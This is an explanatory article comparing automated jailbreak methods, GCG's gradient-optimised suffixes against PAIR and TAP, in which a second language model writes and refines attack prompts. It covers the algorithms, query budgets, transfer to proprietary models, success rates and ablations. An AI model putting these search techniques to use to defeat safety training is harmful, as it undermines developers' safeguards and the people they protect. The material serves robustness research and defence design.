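# Why gradient-optimised suffixes transfer poorly to proprietary chat models while attacks written by a second language model do better

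## What are the two kinds of attack, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. People found the early ones by hand, using role-plays and trick instructions. Since 2023, researchers have had programs that find jailbreaks with some reliability, which they use largely to test how well a model's safety training holds up.

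Most comparisons involve two kinds of attack. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the internal calculations of an open model to choose a string of word fragments and punctuation marks, usually meaningless to a reader, and adds it to the end of a request. A few months later, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which a second language model writes a prompt in ordinary English and revises it based on the reply. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) extends PAIR by trying several revisions at each step and dropping the weak ones. On proprietary models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, GCG's strings have tended to do worse than the prompts from PAIR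 and TAP. The reason is hard to isolate because the methods differ in several ways at once.

### How a chat model answers and refuses

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. After "The capital of France is", a trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Zou and colleagues write this as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ tokens. To produce a reply, the software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is therefore a product:

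$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the text before it, so a change to the prompt or to the first few words of the reply can shift everything that follows.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the usual stages of training in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token on a very large body of internet text, and picks up some abilities its developer wants and some it does not. Next, supervised fine-tuning trains it on a smaller set of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the chat model more likely to give answers that score well. Developers teach refusal in these later stages, so that the model responds to a forbidden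 request by putting most of its probability on openings such as "I can't help with that". The model still retains most of what it learned in pre-training, and jailbreaks exploit this.

A person using a chat model controls only their own message, which the developer's software places inside a longer text. That text normally starts with standing instructions (the system prompt) and ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. Both kinds of attack change only the user's message. GCG keeps the request as it was and adds an adversarial suffix, giving "[request] [optimised string]". PAIR may replace the entire message, for instance with a paragraph that sets the request inside a story. GCG is a token-level attack because it searches over individual tokens, and PAIR is a prompt-level attack because it revises meaningful prompts.

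*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, gives a definition that covers both kinds of attack. The attack is a transformation $T$ that turns a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$, which the model would normally refuse, into a new prompt, $P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$. The model answers the new prompt with a reply $R$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, decides that $R$ fulfils the original request. The judge compares $R$ with $P_{\text{harm}}$ and never receives $P_j$, because the transformation may have changed the wording enough to hide the intent. Chao and colleagues, however, give their judge the rewritten prompt as context.

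*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from indirect prompt injection by the attacker's aim and position. In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, who types directly into the model to get content that safety training forbids. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in an email, web page or document for an AI agent to retrieve while working for somebody else. The agent may then carry out those instructions, for example by sending a message the user never asked for, and the user is often the one harmed. The requested action need not involve forbidden content. Hofer and colleagues adapted both GCG and TAP to injection, so their experiments are relevant to comparing the two search methods, but they measure whether an agent takes an action rather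 than whether a model abandons a refusal.

### What an API returns and what it withholds

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and compute gradients. A gradient shows whether a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a particular reply, and by how much.

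The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini models keep the weights and offer an API, an interface through which outside software sends prompts and receives replies, mainly as text. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its API as it stood in September 2026, a reply holds either output text or a refusal, and a developer can request extras such as the log probability of each output token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an older guide, explains that the API could also list up to five of the most likely alternatives at each position. The tokens of the model's hidden reasoning are available only in encrypted form. The extras do not include weights or gradients.

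Other providers return less information, at least through some interfaces. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programmers call Claude models with OpenAI's software. As of October 2026, that layer ignores requests for log probabilities, though the page does not say this about Anthropic's own API.

Security researchers call the two situations white-box and black-box, though they draw the line in different places. NIST uses "white-box" only for full knowledge of a system, including its training data, and calls the cases between the extremes "gray-box". Hofer and colleagues use narrower definitions that fit this subject better. White-box access means access to the weights, and so to gradients, while black-box access means the ability to send prompts and read the text that comes back. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker also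 gets numerical confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, where only the final output is available. An API that returns log probabilities comes close to the score-based case, and one that returns only text is nearer to the decision-based case.

### Source, target and success rate

An attacker can develop a prompt on one model and use it on another. The source model is the one on which the attacker develops the attack, and the target model is the one whose refusals the attack is meant to overcome. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a jailbreaking method as a procedure that takes a system $L_0$, a set of requests and a judge, and returns a set of prompt transformations, which the tester then applies to a target system $L$. If $L_0 = L$, the attack is direct. If $L_0 \neq L$, it is a transfer attack, in which the attacker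 finishes the work on the source model and sends the result to the target unchanged.

Transfer attacks are older than chat models. Researchers who attacked image classifiers through an API would train a substitute classifier, use white-box access to compute an attack on it, and try the result on the real one. With language models, attackers can often skip the training because a capable substitute is free to download. For this reason, NIST names open-weight models as a feasible way to attack closed systems.

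Transfer between models is separate from universality, though the two often appear together. A universal suffix is a single string meant to work on many different requests. Zou and colleagues wanted both properties, so they optimised one suffix over many requests and several open models together. But a suffix that works on dozens of requests to one model can fail on every other model, and a suffix made for one request can also work on a second model.

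The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR). For a test set of $n$ forbidden requests,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

where $P_i$ is the $i$-th request in its original form, $R_i$ is the target's reply to the attack on that request, and $J$ is the judge's verdict: 1 for success, 0 for failure. If 30 requests out of 100 succeed, the ASR is 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name misleads, because the rate counts goals met and not attempts made. Suppose a method tries 60 different prompts for each of 100 requests and gets through exactly once on 30 of them. Only one prompt in 200 has worked, but testers who count a request as met after any single success will report an ASR of 30%. The figure therefore depends on how many tries each request received and on how the testers combined them, as well as on the judge.

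### Three differences in one comparison

Studies that find GCG suffixes do worse than PAIR prompts on an API-only model are usually comparing attacks that differ in three ways at once. First, GCG produces a meaningless string, while PAIR produces readable language. Second, GCG uses gradients to guide its search, while PAIR and TAP use the target's replies and a judge's verdict on them. Third, the GCG suffix was optimised on a different model, while the PAIR prompt was refined through exchanges with the target itself.

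| Attack on an API-only model | Kind of text | Search signal | Relation to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, transferred | Token-level: the request plus an optimised string | Gradients of one or more open source models | Transfer: developed elsewhere, sent unchanged |
| PAIR | Prompt-level: ordinary language | The target's replies and a judge's verdicts | Direct: revised while querying the target |
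| TAP | Prompt-level: ordinary language | The target's replies and an evaluator's scores | Direct: revised while querying the target |

A gap between the first row and the other two could come from any of the columns or a combination of them, but the columns do not always vary together. The survey by Xu and colleagues classifies several dozen attacks by kind of text and by access. In it, AutoDAN needs white-box access but mixes token-level and prompt-level text, and PAL uses an open model to help it search over tokens while querying a black-box target. The standard methods can also be used as either direct or transfer attacks. GCG is a direct attack when run against an open model such as Vicuna, and PAIR became a transfer attack when Chao and colleagues took prompts it had developed on Vicuna or GPT-4 and sent them unchanged to other models. Cases like these make it possible to separate the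 effect of access from the effect of the text.

GCG has to rely on transfer to attack a proprietary model because it needs the model's weights. At each step it computes the gradient of its objective with respect to every token in the suffix, which means working backwards through all the model's layers. Log probabilities cannot replace the gradient. They show how likely the model found the tokens it produced, and perhaps a few alternatives, but not how those likelihoods would change if the attacker swapped one token of the suffix for another. An attacker could find that out by making the swap and querying again, and NIST describes methods that estimate gradients from scores in roughly this way, but GCG would need too many queries. Chao and colleagues put the budget of their GCG runs at about 256,000 queries per request. PAL is one attempt to get around this with a helper model. GCG as published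 does not query the target for guidance, so Chao and colleagues gave direct-attack figures for it only on Vicuna and Llama 2, the two open models among their seven targets. The same restriction applied in 2026, when Hofer and colleagues optimised GCG injections on small open-weight models and then tried them on GPT-5 without further optimisation.

PAIR needs only the access to the target model that any paying customer has. It sends the target a prompt, gets a verdict on the reply from the judge, and passes the prompt, reply and verdict to the attacker model, the language model that writes the next version of the prompt. The attacker model can also be accessed through an API. TAP has the same requirements, so both methods can attack a proprietary model directly, and transfer is optional.

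The two explanations call for different defences. If PAIR and TAP do better because they can keep querying the target, then query limits, account monitoring and bans address the cause. If they do better because of the language they use, an attacker could perfect a prompt on another model and send it to the target in a single query, so the defence has to come from safety training and filters that respond to what a prompt means.

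## How does GCG search for a suffix?

GCG treats jailbreaking as an optimisation problem. It searches for suffix tokens that minimise a loss, which measures only how unlikely the model is to begin its reply with a chosen agreeing phrase, called the affirmative target. The loss does not measure how harmful the reply is.

### The affirmative target

For the request "Write a poem about rain", the affirmative target would be "Sure, here is a poem about rain". If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, suffix included, and $x^\star$ is the target phrase of $H$ tokens, Zou and colleagues define the loss as

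$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the phrase, and it grows as the phrase becomes less likely. Suppose a model gives the first token, "Sure", a probability of 0.001 and each of seven later tokens a probability of 0.9. With natural logarithms, the first token contributes 6.9 to the loss and the other seven together contribute 0.7. Real runs show the same imbalance. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tracked the loss of the first, second, fourth and eighth target tokens while GCG ran, and found that the first was the main obstacle. The reply turns towards agreement or refusal at that token.

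The attack aims at the opening of the reply because a model that starts by agreeing tends to go on to answer. Zou and colleagues also considered aiming for a complete harmful answer or for the single word "Sure". A complete answer would tie the search to a single request and to one of the many wordings the model might use. With "Sure" alone, a suffix that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" would make the word very likely but produce only a joke. They therefore chose an opening that repeats the request.

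A suffix can make a model agree to a request without making it give a relevant answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes GCG runs on two open Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, in which the models agreed but wrote about topics such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the replies averaged 0.049 and 0.026.

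### One step of the search

An attacker can only change text by replacing whole tokens, whereas the brightness of a pixel can be adjusted slightly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even for a given suffix, there are about 640,000 ways to replace a single token, too many to test at every step.

GCG uses the gradient to decide which swaps are worth testing. Inside the software, each token can take the form of a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this list by a table of embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens internally. Because multiplication also works on fractions, it makes mathematical sense to ask how the loss would change if some other token's entry rose slightly above 0, even though no real text contains a fraction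 of a token. A single backward pass through the model answers that question for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix. *TAO-Attack* (2026) writes the answer for token $v$ at position $i$ as a product of two vectors:

$$g_{i,v} = \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}\, \mathbf{e}_v$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding of the token now at position $i$, and $\mathbf{e}_v$ is that of the possible replacement. The more negative $g_{i,v}$ is, the more the swap should lower the loss. With Zou and colleagues' default settings, one step runs as follows.

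1. For each of the 20 positions, GCG lists the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. It makes a batch of 512 copies of the current suffix. In each copy it picks a position at random and replaces the token there with a random one from that position's list.
3. It runs the model on all 512 copies and calculates the exact loss of each.
4. It keeps the copy with the lowest loss, which becomes the starting point of the next step.

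Implementations normally discard any candidate whose tokens change when the software converts them to text and back, as *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes. For instance, if the search places "rain" next to "bow", a tokenizer may read the resulting text as the single token "rainbow". An attacker who can send only text needs the tokenizer to reproduce the tokens that the search chose.

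GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaving the rest of GCG unchanged. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because GCG still chooses from the shortlist using the true loss.

### Why the candidates have to be tested

A toy example shows how the gradient can mislead. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, each with a one-number embedding $z$, and the suffix is one token long. The current token is "chair", and the loss is $\mathcal{L}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}(z-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}$. At "chair", where $z = 0$, the loss is 1 and its slope is $-1$. The gradient for a token with embedding $z$ is therefore $-z$, and the estimated loss after swapping it in is $1 - z$.

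| Token | Embedding $z$ | Gradient | Estimated loss | True loss | Probability of the target phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven | 4 | −4 | −3 | 5 | 0.7% |
| cloud | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.625 | 54% |
| river | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 61% |
| chair (current) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| apple | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 8% |

The token "seven" has the lowest estimated loss but the highest actual loss. Its estimate of −3 is impossible, since a negative loss would require a probability above 1. A method that relied on the gradient alone would switch to "seven" and cut the probability of the target phrase from 37% to under 1%. If GCG shortlists the top three tokens and tests them all, it finds "river". With a shortlist of two, it would miss "river" and choose "cloud", which still improves on "chair". The result also depends on the random batch, because the published algorithm takes the best candidate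 in the batch even if it is worse than the current suffix. A batch containing only "seven" would raise the loss to 5.

The estimate fails because it assumes that the slope measured at "chair" stays the same all the way to "seven", whose embedding is far away. *TAO-Attack* describes this as a general weakness of GCG's ranking, which can favour a token because its embedding is distant, even if it lies in a poor direction. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which studies a different search problem, notes that such estimates are most accurate close to the starting point and that GCG's large batches compensate for the errors.

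Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how noisy the ranking is when GCG searches for text that activates chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their figures may not hold exactly for jailbreaks, which have a different goal. Among candidates drawn from the top 1,024 tokens, the helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks, so a high rank hardly raised the chance of any improvement, although the largest improvements clustered near the top. Runs from the same starting prompt often ended with quite different results, depending on which candidates were drawn at random. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that no effective suffix exists.

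### What a run costs

By default, GCG runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each step, so it evaluates the loss 256,000 times for one request. Chao and colleagues' query count for GCG comes from this calculation. Each step tests only a tenth of the shortlisted swaps and less than a thousandth of all possible ones.

Success depends heavily on this budget. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) ran GCG for at most an hour on a compressed version of Llama-3-8B and reports a 0% success rate, which it attributes partly to the time limit. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports 56% for plain GCG on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The two set-ups differ in more than time, but a low success rate for GCG means little unless the number of steps and the batch size are also reported.

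### One suffix for many requests and several models

The procedure so far produces a suffix for one request on one model. To get a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the losses over many requests, and they add up over models as well if the suffix is meant to transfer:

$$\min_{s}\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathcal{L}_m\!\left(x^{(j)} \,\|\, s\right)$$

Here $s$ is the shared suffix, $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th request, $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the loss on model $m$, and the double bar means that $s$ follows the request. Each request has its own affirmative target. GCG limits the size of each request's gradient so that no single request dominates, then sums the gradients to choose the shortlist. It sums the exact losses to pick the winner.

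Zou and colleagues used 25 requests. The search begins with one and adds the next only when the suffix works on every request so far. They found this more effective than optimising for all 25 from the start. With all 25 requests active on two models, each step needs 25,600 evaluations, compared with 512 for one request on one model.

Summing gradients over models requires a shared tokenizer. A gradient has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so the sum is meaningless if entry 4,000 stands for "cloud" in one model and "ing" in another. If the vocabularies differ in size, the gradients have different lengths and cannot be added at all. The exact losses can be summed across models with different tokenizers, because each is a single number that any model can compute from the same text. Only the shortlist requires a shared tokenizer, but that is enough to narrow the choice of source models.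 Zou and colleagues used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, two sets of chat models built on Llama. They made two suffixes on the Vicuna models alone and a third on all four models, then tried all three on GPT, Claude and PaLM 2.

Zou and colleagues noticed that some of the suffixes were partly readable and contained a recognisable instruction to begin the reply with agreement, even though the search had started from an arbitrary string and the loss does not reward meaning. They had the impression that this happened more often when they combined several requests and models.

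### The 2023 results and the methods before GCG

Most of GCG's parts come from earlier attacks. HotFlip (2017), an attack on text classifiers, ranked replacements by the same one-hot gradient but took the top-ranked one without testing any others. AutoPrompt (2020) added a testing stage, in which it chose one position at each step and evaluated several replacements there. GCG's main change was to spread the same number of tests over all positions at each step.

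Other methods avoid swapping tokens directly. An attacker can optimise the embeddings as continuous numbers. Zou and colleagues found such attacks almost trivial to build, but the optimised embeddings usually don't correspond to any text that can be typed. PEZ (2023) addresses this by repeatedly rounding the embeddings to those of real tokens. GBDA (2021) optimises a probability distribution over the tokens at each position, then draws a suffix from these distributions.

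Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA on AdvBench, a benchmark they built from 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours. An attack succeeded if the model produced the exact string or made a reasonable attempt at the behaviour, which sometimes took human judgement to assess. All four methods optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps, and each percentage below comes from 100 test cases.

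| Test | Model | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual strings | Vicuna-7B | 0% | 0% | 25% | 88% |
| Individual strings | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| Individual behaviours | Vicuna-7B | 4% | 11% | 95% | 99% |
| Individual behaviours | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 0% | 45% | 56% |
| Universal suffix, held-out behaviours | Vicuna-7B | 6% | 3% | 98% | 98% |
| Universal suffix, held-out behaviours | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 1% | 35% | 84% |

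GCG's lead over AutoPrompt depends on how hard the task is. On Vicuna, which has weak safety training, both methods elicited nearly every behaviour. GCG does better when the target is an exact string or when one suffix has to work on many requests to Llama 2. Since both methods used the same batch size and shortlist length, the difference must come from GCG searching all positions together.

GCG has kept its advantage as an optimiser. *Claudini* (2026) gave 33 methods equal computing power to make five open models output random ten-token strings. GCG reached an average loss of 4.4, compared with 9.2 for AutoPrompt, 11.0 for GBDA and 11.2 for PEZ.

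Oddly, the table shows that on Llama 2 a single suffix tuned on 25 requests worked on 84% of held-out requests, while suffixes tuned to their own request worked on only 56%. The universal run does far more computation, and combining many gradients may keep the search from getting stuck, but later work has reproduced the lower figure more closely than the higher one. For suffixes tuned to one request on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Jeong and colleagues got 52%, and Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) got 40% in *Beyond Suffixes*. The universal suffix that Liu and colleagues used as a baseline worked on only 19.5% of held-out requests. They took their requests from HarmBench, a later benchmark, and used its classifier to judge the replies, so either change could account for part of the drop.

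### Does GCG get weaker as models get larger?

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the sharpest decline in GCG's success as models get larger. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% to LLaMA-3.2-1B and 4.0% to GPT-OSS-20B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Tan and colleagues suggest that a greedy search gets stuck more easily in larger models because their loss landscapes are more complex.

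Their experiment cannot show that size is the cause, because the three models come from three developers and had different safety training, and GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers. The search ran for only 200 steps with a batch of 100, which makes 20,000 evaluations, less than a tenth of the default. GCG still had a 12.3% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B when the requests were for harmful code.

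Comparing models within a family separates the effect of size from differences between developers. Jeong and colleagues found no decline between Llama-2-7B (52%) and Llama-2-13B (58%), though with 50 requests the difference is only three cases. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) covered a much wider range of sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned models from the open Pythia family, which had no safety training, into classifiers and used GCG to make them mislabel text. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

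The pattern was much more consistent for chat models that had received safety training. Among Qwen2.5-Instruct models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each model resisted GCG better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training, because in their other experiments larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of resistance. On this account, size helps a model learn to refuse but gives little protection by itself.

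GCG's success rate can also vary widely between models of the same size. Eddoubi and colleagues ran GCG on five open chat models of about 7 billion parameters, using the same requests and GPT-4 judge for each. It succeeded on 94% of requests to Mistral and 11% of those to DeepSeek. That gap is larger than any shown to result from size alone.

### Is the end of the prompt the best place?

The loss doesn't require the optimised tokens to come last. Eddoubi and colleagues also ran GCG with the tokens in front of the request, and neither position was consistently better. The prefix did better on Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%), the suffix did better on Mistral (94% against 71%), and there was almost no difference on DeepSeek.

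Jeong and colleagues tried every gap between tokens in 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, inserting five optimised tokens and running 100 steps each time. The end of the prompt never gave the lowest loss. This is weaker evidence against using a suffix than it appears, because it compares one position with the best of all the others. A 15-token request has 16 insertion points, so by chance the end would give the lowest loss in only about three of 50 requests. Their full-length runs provide stronger evidence. In these, they spread 20 tokens over the positions that received the most attention inside the model. Success rose from 52% to 80% on Llama-2-7B but did not change on Mistral or Qwen2.5. Restricting GCG to a suffix therefore lowers its success rate on some models but not on others.

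Placing the optimised text after the request saves computation. A model can store its calculations for the start of a text and reuse them as long as that part stays the same, so it can process the request once and then test many suffixes. If the optimised text came first, the model would have to process the request again for every candidate.

The position of the optimised tokens also matters for defence. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia classifiers to resist GCG suffixes, then moved the optimised tokens elsewhere in the prompt. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the tokens sat nine tenths of the way through, but no model of any size reliably resisted tokens placed at the start. The prefix attack needed so much compute that this second test covered only one training run per model. Training on suffixes alone had taught the models to resist optimised tokens near the end of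 a prompt, but an attacker can place them elsewhere.

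## How do PAIR and TAP use a second model to write attacks?

PAIR uses a language model's suggestions where GCG uses a gradient. Chao and colleagues took the idea from social engineering, in which one person talks another into breaking a rule. Neither PAIR nor TAP trains a model, so any adaptation comes from the text the attacker model receives.

### PAIR's loop

The tester first gives the attacker model standing instructions, which state the forbidden request, describe a general approach and include a few examples. The conversation history starts empty. The published pseudocode then repeats these steps, up to a maximum of $K$ rounds:

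1. The attacker model receives the history and writes a prompt $P$.
2. The target receives $P$ and returns a reply $R$.
3. The judge receives $P$ and $R$ and returns a score $S$, which is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.
4. If $S = 1$, the search stops and returns $P$. Otherwise the software adds $P$, $R$ and $S$ to the history, and the next round begins.

The attacker model receives the whole history, so it can adjust to how earlier prompts failed. Before each new prompt, it also writes a short assessment of what to change. The target receives only the current prompt, as if in a new chat, so its earlier refusals don't affect its next reply.

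In their main experiments, Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge, an open model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Since a verdict of 1 ends the search, the attacker model only ever receives scores of 0. Its only informative feedback is the target model's reply. A partial answer shows which wording was more effective, while a flat refusal provides little information. PAIR can also use a judge that gives scores from 1 to 10 and counts only a 10 as success, as TAP normally does.

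The judge's mistakes affect the search as well as the final count. On 100 replies that three experts had labelled, Llama Guard mistook 7% of the harmless ones for jailbreaks and missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Mistaking a harmless reply for a jailbreak ends the search with a prompt that doesn't work, while missing a real jailbreak wastes queries on a request that the target has already answered.

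### Thirty short searches

Chao and colleagues run 30 copies of the loop, called streams, for at most three rounds each, so a request takes at most 90 queries to the target. The streams share no history. They differ because the attacker model samples its words at random and because its standing instructions come in three versions, based on role-playing, appeals to logic and appeals to authority. On Vicuna, the role-playing version alone found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks.

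PAIR uses many short streams, a design chosen after trying up to 12 rounds per stream. Attacks were most likely to succeed in the first or second round, and each further round added less. Beyond 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

Most successes would come early even if the feedback had no effect, so their timing doesn't show how much the feedback matters. Suppose that 30 streams run in parallel and every prompt has a 5% chance of working, regardless of earlier prompts. The chance of at least one success in the first round is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. The second round adds 17 percentage points and the third fewer than 4, because few requests are left to solve. Real requests also vary in difficulty, and the easy ones drop out first. Comparing 90 prompts written without feedback with 30 streams of three rounds would give a better estimate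 of what the feedback contributes.

The attacker model's instructions also contain examples of prompts that work, so its early attempts are more likely to succeed.

### What TAP adds

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reports two inefficiencies in PAIR. All of PAIR's streams start from the same empty history, so many first prompts take nearly the same approach. Most of its prompts also drift off topic, meaning that even a full answer would not contain what the original request asked for. If the request were for a bread recipe, a prompt for a scene in a novel where a baker reads out the recipe would be on topic, but one about the smell of a bakery would not. An off-topic prompt in the history also makes the next one more likely to be off topic.

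TAP arranges its prompts in a tree. Each node holds a prompt and the conversation that led to it, and the nodes at the ends of the branches are called leaves. Mehrotra and colleagues used Vicuna-13B as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the evaluator, which both checks the topic and acts as the judge. With their settings, one round works as follows:

1. For each leaf, the attacker model writes four revised prompts.
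2. The evaluator compares each revision with the original request, and TAP deletes those that are off topic.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If more than ten leaves remain, TAP keeps the ten with the highest scores and deletes the rest.

The search continues until the tree is ten levels deep. The topic check comes before the query, so an off-topic prompt uses one call to the attacker model and one to the evaluator but is never sent to the target.

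PAIR is a special case of TAP. If the attacker model writes one revision instead of four and TAP deletes nothing, the tree becomes one PAIR stream, a single chain in which each prompt revises the one before. PAIR usually runs 30 separate streams, each limited to three rounds however promising its replies are. TAP instead uses the scores to decide which lines of attack get more attempts.

Mehrotra and colleagues put TAP's maximum at 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 queries per request. This is a slight overestimate, because TAP can send only four prompts in the first round and 16 in the second. Most searches use far fewer queries. On Llama 2, TAP failed on 96% of requests but averaged only 66 queries.

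### An invented search

In the smaller tree below, the attacker model writes three revisions per leaf and TAP keeps the best two. Each letter stands for a prompt, and A3 is the third revision of A. The scores are made up.

| Round | Prompts written | Deleted as off topic | Sent to the target, with scores | Leaves kept | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B | A: 1, C: 4 | A, C | 2 |
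| 2 | A1, A2, A3, C1, C2, C3 | A2, C3 | A1: 2, A3: 5, C1: 3, C2: 7 | A3, C2 | 6 |
| 3 | A3a, A3b, A3c, C2a, C2b, C2c | A3b, C2a | A3a: 4, A3c: 10 | Search ends | 8 |

The winning prompt, A3c, descends from A, which had the lowest possible score in the first round. If TAP had kept only one leaf, it would have deleted A and never reached A3c. Keeping several leaves protects the search against misleading early scores.

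Only eight of the search's 46 model calls go to the target. The attacker model makes 15 calls to write prompts, and the evaluator makes 15 to check their topic and eight to score the target's replies. C2b and C2c pass the topic check but never reach the target, because A3c succeeds first. If the software sent each round's prompts all at once to save time, the target would receive ten prompts.

### Which parts make a difference?

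Both groups of researchers reran their methods with parts removed. Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on Vicuna with the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with 50 requests from AdvBench.

| Version | Target | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, complete | Vicuna | 93% | 13.0 |
| PAIR without examples in the instructions | Vicuna | 76% | 14.0 |
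| PAIR without self-assessment | Vicuna | 87% | 14.7 |
| TAP, complete | GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without off-topic removal | GPT-4 Turbo | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 33.1 |

The query averages are not comparable between the two methods, since PAIR's cover only successful requests and TAP's also include failures.

The effect of self-assessment is uncertain. Removing it lowered PAIR's success rate by six points, but the complete version varied by about as much between this test (93%) and the main experiments (88%), which used the same attacker model and target. The 17-point drop after removing the examples is more convincing, and Chao and colleagues noticed that the prompts also became more direct and less creative. PAIR's success therefore depends partly on examples that people put in the instructions, although it still succeeded on about three quarters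 of requests without them.

Removing TAP's topic check more than doubled the number of queries, yet the success rate fell from 84% to 72%. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that off-topic prompts can fill all ten places in the tree and push out the useful ones. This is possible because a refusal and an irrelevant answer can both score 1, and TAP breaks ties arbitrarily. The fall amounts to six requests out of 50, so chance may explain part of it.

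Removing branching caused the largest drop, leaving TAP with a 48% success rate, close to the 44% that PAIR achieved on the same model. To compensate for the smaller search, Mehrotra and colleagues ran this version 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. But it averaged only 33.1 queries per request. Even if all the queries went to the 52% of requests that failed, those requests averaged only about 64 queries each, which is fewer than two per run out of a possible ten or so. The topic check probably removed most of the other prompts, and a chain without branches has no alternatives to continue from. This version therefore did very little refinement, and its low success rate may reflect short searches as much as the lack of branches.

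### Time, money and exposure

With Vicuna as the target, PAIR found a jailbreak in an average of 34 seconds, for about $0.03 in API fees and without a GPU of its own. GCG took 1.8 hours and 72 GB of memory on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. PAIR was therefore about 190 times faster, but Vicuna is an easy target. PAIR needed ten queries per success on Vicuna and 56 on Llama 2, and when it fails on a request, it uses all 90 queries it is allowed.

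TAP's query count understates its cost, because GPT-4 also has to check and score the prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues report spending less than $3 per request on the proprietary models they attacked. That upper limit is about a hundred times PAIR's figure, although TAP's targets and judge were also more expensive.

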